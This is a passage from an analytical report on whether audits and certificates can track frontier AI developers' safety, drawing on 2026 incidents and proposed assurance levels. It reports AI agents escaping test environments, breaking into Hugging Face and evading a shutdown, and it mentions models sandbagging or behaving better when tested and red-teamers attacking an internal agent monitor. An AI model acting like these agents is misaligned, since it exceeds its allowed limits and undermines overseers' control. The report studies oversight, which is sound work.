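The answers below rely on the scopes that the companies publish. The full audit reports may define some of them more broadly.

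| Incident | What failed | Within an existing certificate's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Access to customer data | Unclear what DeepSeek had certified; a normal product audit would cover it |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel, November 2025 | A supplier's security | Partly: audits cover how OpenAI manages suppliers, not the supplier's own systems |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of OpenAI's research systems | Not SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 as published; possibly ISO/IEC 42001 |
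| Four Claude incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | A tester's environment and the models' judgment | Not the environment; ISO/IEC 42001 may cover how Anthropic manages testers and tests its models |
| OpenAI model at Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | A tester's environment | Not the environment; possibly the management of testers |
| Meta model, disclosed August 2026 | A tester's environment | No known certificate |
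| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Unclear limits on internet use | No: the institute ran the test |
| Google models, disclosed September 2026 | Limits on models during tests | Unlikely under product certificates |
| ChatGPT users' images, reported September 2026 | Protection of user data from agents | Unclear: depends on which system held the images |
| Government websites, summer 2026 | Agents exceeded their instructions | Unclear: depends on whether they were part of a product |
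| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Network filter and automatic shutdown | Not SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 as published; possibly ISO/IEC 42001 |

The published certificates mostly cover systems that handle customer data, because customers ask for them. That scope leaves out anyone who isn't a customer. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's research agents, and a SOC 2 report on ChatGPT Enterprise was never meant to protect it. OpenAI's customers could have insisted on a wider scope but had little reason to.

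Including the research systems might have helped. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Auditors already check for exposed passwords, excessive access rights and open network connections. OpenAI partly agrees, but adds that its models' abilities had grown faster than it expected. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which auditors can't find by checking a list of known ones.

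The failed shutdown in September is a better example of what an audit could find. For a SOC 2 Type II report, the accountant would need evidence that the shutdown system worked, most simply by triggering it and timing the result. The accountant could check OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds the same way.

Testing companies pose a different problem, since an audit of the developer's systems may not cover theirs. In its August review, Anthropic found that its internal security had played no part in the first three incidents, because they took place in someone else's environment. Even a perfect audit of Anthropic's computers would therefore have missed the cause, just as an audit that excludes a subcontractor misses failures there. Anthropic now asks testers who use models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is closed before each test and to monitor the model in real time.

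None of the certificates directly tests whether a model will stop when it realises it is attacking a real company. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask whether Anthropic tested its models' behaviour before release. Anthropic did, but it says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It could therefore have followed a sound testing procedure and still missed the problem.

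### Too few firms for a correlation

There are too few frontier AI developers and incidents to calculate a meaningful correlation between certificates and incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have certificates, and all have disclosed incidents. If every developer holds a certificate, holding one has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help predict which developers will have incidents.

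Suppose three of six developers hold a certificate. If all three uncertified developers had an incident and none of the certified ones did, that would still be weak evidence that certification predicts fewer incidents, because there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result even if certification made no difference. A single incident at a certified developer would make the evidence much weaker.

It isn't clear how to count the incidents either. Anthropic's cases could be counted as seven test runs, four incidents or one failure by a contractor, Irregular, to close its environment. OpenAI's case also came from Irregular, so the same weakness affected at least two developers. As with the flawed Infineon chips, treating each case as independent would overstate the evidence.

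A fair comparison also requires the number of tests each developer ran. Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs, of which six, or roughly one in 23,500, were part of its first three incidents. Without similar figures from other developers, a company that ran few tests could look safer than one that ran many.

Detection bias may be the largest problem. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it initially missed the fourth case. It found that case while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A developer that never searched would have no incidents to report. The industry also had no common standard for what to disclose when OpenAI published its six extra cases, so a developer with a short list may have a higher threshold for reporting.

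## Whether a certificate for frontier AI developers could track their conduct

The certificates that frontier AI developers hold today mostly cover the products they sell, while the worst incidents of 2026 began in research and testing systems. A broader certificate could cover those systems too. Researchers have proposed audits of whole companies, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. It would be hard to tell whether passing such an audit tracked a developer's conduct, because there are few developers to compare.

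### What customers can't see

Cihon and colleagues argue that certification suits AI because much of what matters about it is hidden from buyers. They distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can learn about "credence attributes" only by observing a product many times. For instance, a hospital would have to collect thousands of conversations to discover that a chatbot gives worse answers to older patients. Outsiders can't observe "Potemkin attributes" at all. However long the hospital uses the chatbot, it won't learn how thoroughly the developer tested it or whether the developer's research agents can get onto the internet, because finding out requires an inspection inside the company.

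The same paper describes ways a certificate can fail even if the certifier is honest. One is the "waterbed effect", in which suppressing a problem in one place makes it appear in another. For example, a certificate that covered only released models might encourage a developer to keep its riskiest models for internal use. Technical criteria can also become outdated. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend emphasising governance rules that stay useful as the technology changes, and updating technical tests as methods improve.

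### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

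Under the proposal, auditors would mainly assess the company as a whole, because accurate findings about one system can still mislead readers about the company. The auditor may have examined the best-behaved of many models, or one whose settings changed the following week. Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. A company may protect its public product well but its research computers badly, which is close to what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

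Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Anything the company hides; differences between documents and practice |
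| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems in systems it didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
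| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that in three weeks of testing it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That auditor would have had no reason to look at the research network that OpenAI's agents escaped from. An AAL-2 auditor would see information on past incidents and might have asked about the unexplained activity in May. At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope unless there is a reason to exclude them.

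Only the first two levels were realistic when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

Cost is unlikely to stop frontier AI developers from being audited. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Large American companies already pay sums in this range for SOC audits.

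A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily mistake "AAL-3" for a sign that the company is safer. The assurance levels of the Common Criteria also rank how closely a laboratory examined a product, and they had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities later found in the products. A useful certificate would have to state both the level and the auditor's conclusion.

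### Six developers are too few

Suppose an auditor certifies six developers and none of them has a serious incident for two years. That is 12 firm-years without an incident, which sounds reassuring. But if each developer had a yearly chance p of an incident, independent of the others, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^12. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

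A clean record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an incident rate of up to about 22% a year. If six developers each had that rate, they would together average more than one incident a year.

Showing that certification affects incident rates is even harder. If uncertified developers had a 10% yearly chance of a serious incident and certified ones had 5%, a study would need about 435 firm-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With three developers in each group, that would take 145 years. If all six were certified at once, researchers could only compare the years before with the years after, and would need about 72 years of each.

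The most severe events would be even rarer. If each of six developers had a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the first would come after about 17 years on average, so a decade could easily pass without one even if the certificate were worthless.

These figures also assume that incidents are independent. Some real incidents shared a cause, such as the misconfigured tests at Irregular, so the true requirement is higher.

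### Certificates that expire with the model

Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools without changing the model itself. If an AAL-2 audit takes three months and the developer replaces the model a month after the auditor finishes, the certificate covers the model in use for only one month.

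Their remedy is a certificate that states the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. The auditor would flag or downgrade it when one of those conditions changed. The auditor would also review governance thoroughly once or twice a year and carry out an extra review after a new training run or a serious incident, while software monitored the settings that change fastest. However, there is no agreement on how large a change must be to affect the certificate. If every small update suspended it, customers would soon ignore the warnings. If only a new model did, the auditor could miss a company giving an old model access to the internet.

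Another option is to certify only what changes slowly, such as who can stop a training run and how fast the shutdown works. This fits Cihon and colleagues' advice on governance. But it moves back towards certifying that a company has a good process, and Anthropic's pre-release testing process did not reveal how its models would behave in a badly configured test.

### Too few auditors

An auditor of frontier AI needs to understand how models behave, how attackers work and how a large company makes decisions. Few people understand all three, and Brundage and colleagues note that many of those people hold shares in the developers. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of the developers work on narrow technical parts of an audit.

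Independence rules from other industries don't fit such a small market well. Some treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would earn about 17% from each, so it would exceed both limits with every client. It could take on other kinds of customers, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

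Attackers can also get developers' secrets by breaching an auditor, because auditors hold secrets from several developers. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

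### Harm to people who aren't customers

Cihon and colleagues expect certification to change companies' behavior mainly because customers reward it. That incentive works if the customers are the people at risk, but a hospital choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay more to protect a third party's network, such as Hugging Face's.

Suppose a containment system costs a developer $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. It saves outsiders $10 million a year on average, so it is worth having. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the system saves the developer just $1 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. A certificate wouldn't change this unless somebody with power over the developer insisted on one.

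Governments and insurers could do so. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and to clarify whether insurance policies cover damage that AI causes. An insurer that had to pay the $500 million would have good reason to ask for the containment system and an auditor to check that it worked.

### Measuring something more common than disasters

Researchers can test how good an auditor is without waiting for disasters, by using outcomes that happen more often or that they can create on purpose, as the builders of the BuggyCart test shop did.

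| Outcome | What researchers would measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | How often a safeguard fails or an agent leaves its limits without causing serious harm | Events nobody noticed or reported; disasters with different causes |
| Planted faults | The share that the auditor, or the company's own monitoring, finds | Kinds of fault nobody thought of planting |
| Penetration tests | Whether hired attackers get in, and how long they need | Patient state attackers; most insiders; a model's own judgement |
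| Repeat audits | Whether a second team reaches the same conclusion | Blind spots common to both teams; anything the company hides from both |

Counting near misses would make the comparison feasible. If uncertified developers averaged ten a year each and certified ones five, researchers would need about 70 near misses in total to detect the difference, which would take roughly a year and a half with three developers in each group. This estimate again assumes that the events are independent. With so few companies, the comparison also couldn't separate the certificate's effect from other differences between them, however many near misses each one recorded.

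Counts of near misses suffer badly from detection bias because a company can count only the ones it notices. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so a count made during those months would have left it out. An auditor should therefore check how a company searches for near misses before comparing totals.

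Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows what the auditor should find. An oversight body could leave a fake password in a shared service, let a test agent try to reach the internet, or put a false statement in a safety document, then check whether the auditor notices. An auditor that found 18 out of 20 such faults would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If another found only 10, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap, so a month of testing could reveal more about the two auditors than several decades of data on disasters.

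The method has a weakness that BuggyCart didn't, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a model may "sandbag", deliberately performing badly so that it doesn't seem dangerous. A planted fault would then measure the company's monitoring fairly well, but not how the model would behave when it detected no monitoring.

Penetration tests come closest to what a real attacker does. In a recent test of OpenAI's defences against its own models, a METR employee and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. An attacker with more time, or a capable model, could presumably find more.

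Having a second team repeat an audit shows whether the conclusion depends on who carried it out. But if both teams trained at the same few organisations, they might agree and both be wrong.

Researchers could combine these methods to estimate a likelihood ratio even if no disaster has occurred. Suppose auditors examine ten systems at each of six developers and pass 30 of the 60. A separate team that doesn't know the results then tries to break in.

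| | Withstood the attack | Broken into |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the auditor | 24 | 6 |
| Failed by the auditor | 12 | 18 |

The auditor passed 24 of the 36 systems that resisted the attack (67%) and 6 of the 24 that didn't (25%), so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the systems were independent, but systems at one company often share defences. The result would show that the auditor can recognise systems that resist this kind of attack, but not that those systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Too few catastrophes have happened to check that.

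### What METR could and couldn't publish about Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than a product certificate by letting outsiders examine its internal records. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It believes evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company.

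In its largest published assessment under this kind of access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A faster pace leaves less time to test each model before the next one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

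METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. That version's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than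 two".

The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it understated how close the company was to the line and how unsure it was. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses such measures as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A customer or journalist who read only the public report couldn't have known this.

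In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR publishes such findings and takes no fee, unlike the auditors in Gujarat who invented passing results.

But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where the redactions affected them. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more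 than is ideal.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR can't be a real check because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. METR did publish unwelcome conclusions in the reviews, which answers part of this criticism but not the point about authority. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and a company that disliked a review could offer less access next time.

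METR's work with Anthropic isn't a certificate either. It lasted months and drew on interviews and confidential records, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it covered only one question. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and didn't set out to check whether Anthropic's research network was secure.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks certificates would be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control. Cotra thinks outsiders should first produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too and companies can less easily get away with choosing friendly ones.

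This objection is strong for claims such as "our model would not try to deceive us", which nobody knows how to test properly. It is weaker for ordinary security, because auditors already know how to test a shutdown system or look for exposed passwords. Ordinary security failures contributed to several of the 2026 incidents, so a certificate limited to containment and access could be useful long before one that covers a model's intentions.

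### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, could make outside audits routine at the leading American developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December.

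| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

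The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Those standards are also internal, so each company could set its own. If one auditor passes OpenAI and another passes Meta, a customer won't know whether the two companies met the same requirements. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord could still produce useful information if the companies publish what their auditors examined and concluded. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it isn't legally binding, a company that receives a bad report can replace the auditor, and its customers may never hear of it.

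### Laws on reporting incidents

Mandatory reporting would help solve the shortage of data, but the laws define reportable incidents differently. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

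The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so under that definition it would probably qualify only if the agents' behaviour counted as deception of this kind. An injury threshold is reasonable for an emergency service, but it excludes most of the near misses that researchers would need to test a certificate.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, with changes agreed with the legislature, and it was due to take effect at the start of 2027. As signed, neither state's law requires an outside audit, although California's makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors.

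The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. The code gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but not, for example, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The European rules would capture more security failures than California's, but both rely on the developer to notice and report incidents.

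### Who picks the auditor, who pays and who checks

The proposals and current arrangements differ most in how much control they leave to the company under examination.

| Design | Who picks and pays | Scope | Publication | Rechecks | Liability or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's product certificates | The company | Mostly products the company chooses | A certificate, or a report for customers | Yearly audits | Auditors are rarely liable for a breach |
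| White House accord | The company | Safety controls, under its own standards | Not in the December timetable | A board committee reviews compliance | None: the accord is voluntary |
| METR at Anthropic | The company grants access; METR took no payment | One question at a time | Conclusions, with redactions | None by a second team | None beyond reputation |
| AAL-2 | Usually the company, with limits on dependence | Several systems and company practices | A summary or redacted report | A proposed oversight body | The auditor could lose its accreditation |
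| AAL-3 | Someone other than the company pays | All activities | As for AAL-2; oversight body sees everything | The oversight body can inspect the audit | The auditor could lose its accreditation |
| Gujarat's system applied to AI | A regulator assigns; a common fund pays | Set by the regulator | At least to the regulator | A random sample | The auditor's pay depends on accuracy |

Only the Gujarat system has experimental evidence behind it, and copying it for AI would be cheap. A fund could pay about $6 million a year for AAL-2 audits of six developers, and about $2 million more for a second team to repeat two of them. The small number of auditors is a bigger problem than the cost. With only three qualified organisations, a developer would soon know them all, and an auditor who hoped to work at the company one day would still have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting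 periods before people can move between auditors and developers.

A detailed public report would let scientists check the auditor's reasoning, but it could also reveal weaknesses to thieves and research methods to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then, for instance, read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and check whether it supported METR's conclusions, without publishing it. The regulator would need staff with enough expertise to judge the evidence, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the auditors do.

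Making auditors liable for careless work would give them another reason to be thorough, but a small non-profit couldn't pay for a $500 million accident, and the threat of bankruptcy might drive away the few qualified organisations. Liability would be more effective if it fell on the developer, which has the money and controls the systems. The developer would then want insurance, and an insurer that could lose $500 million would have a reason to choose a strict auditor and pay for the recheck itself.
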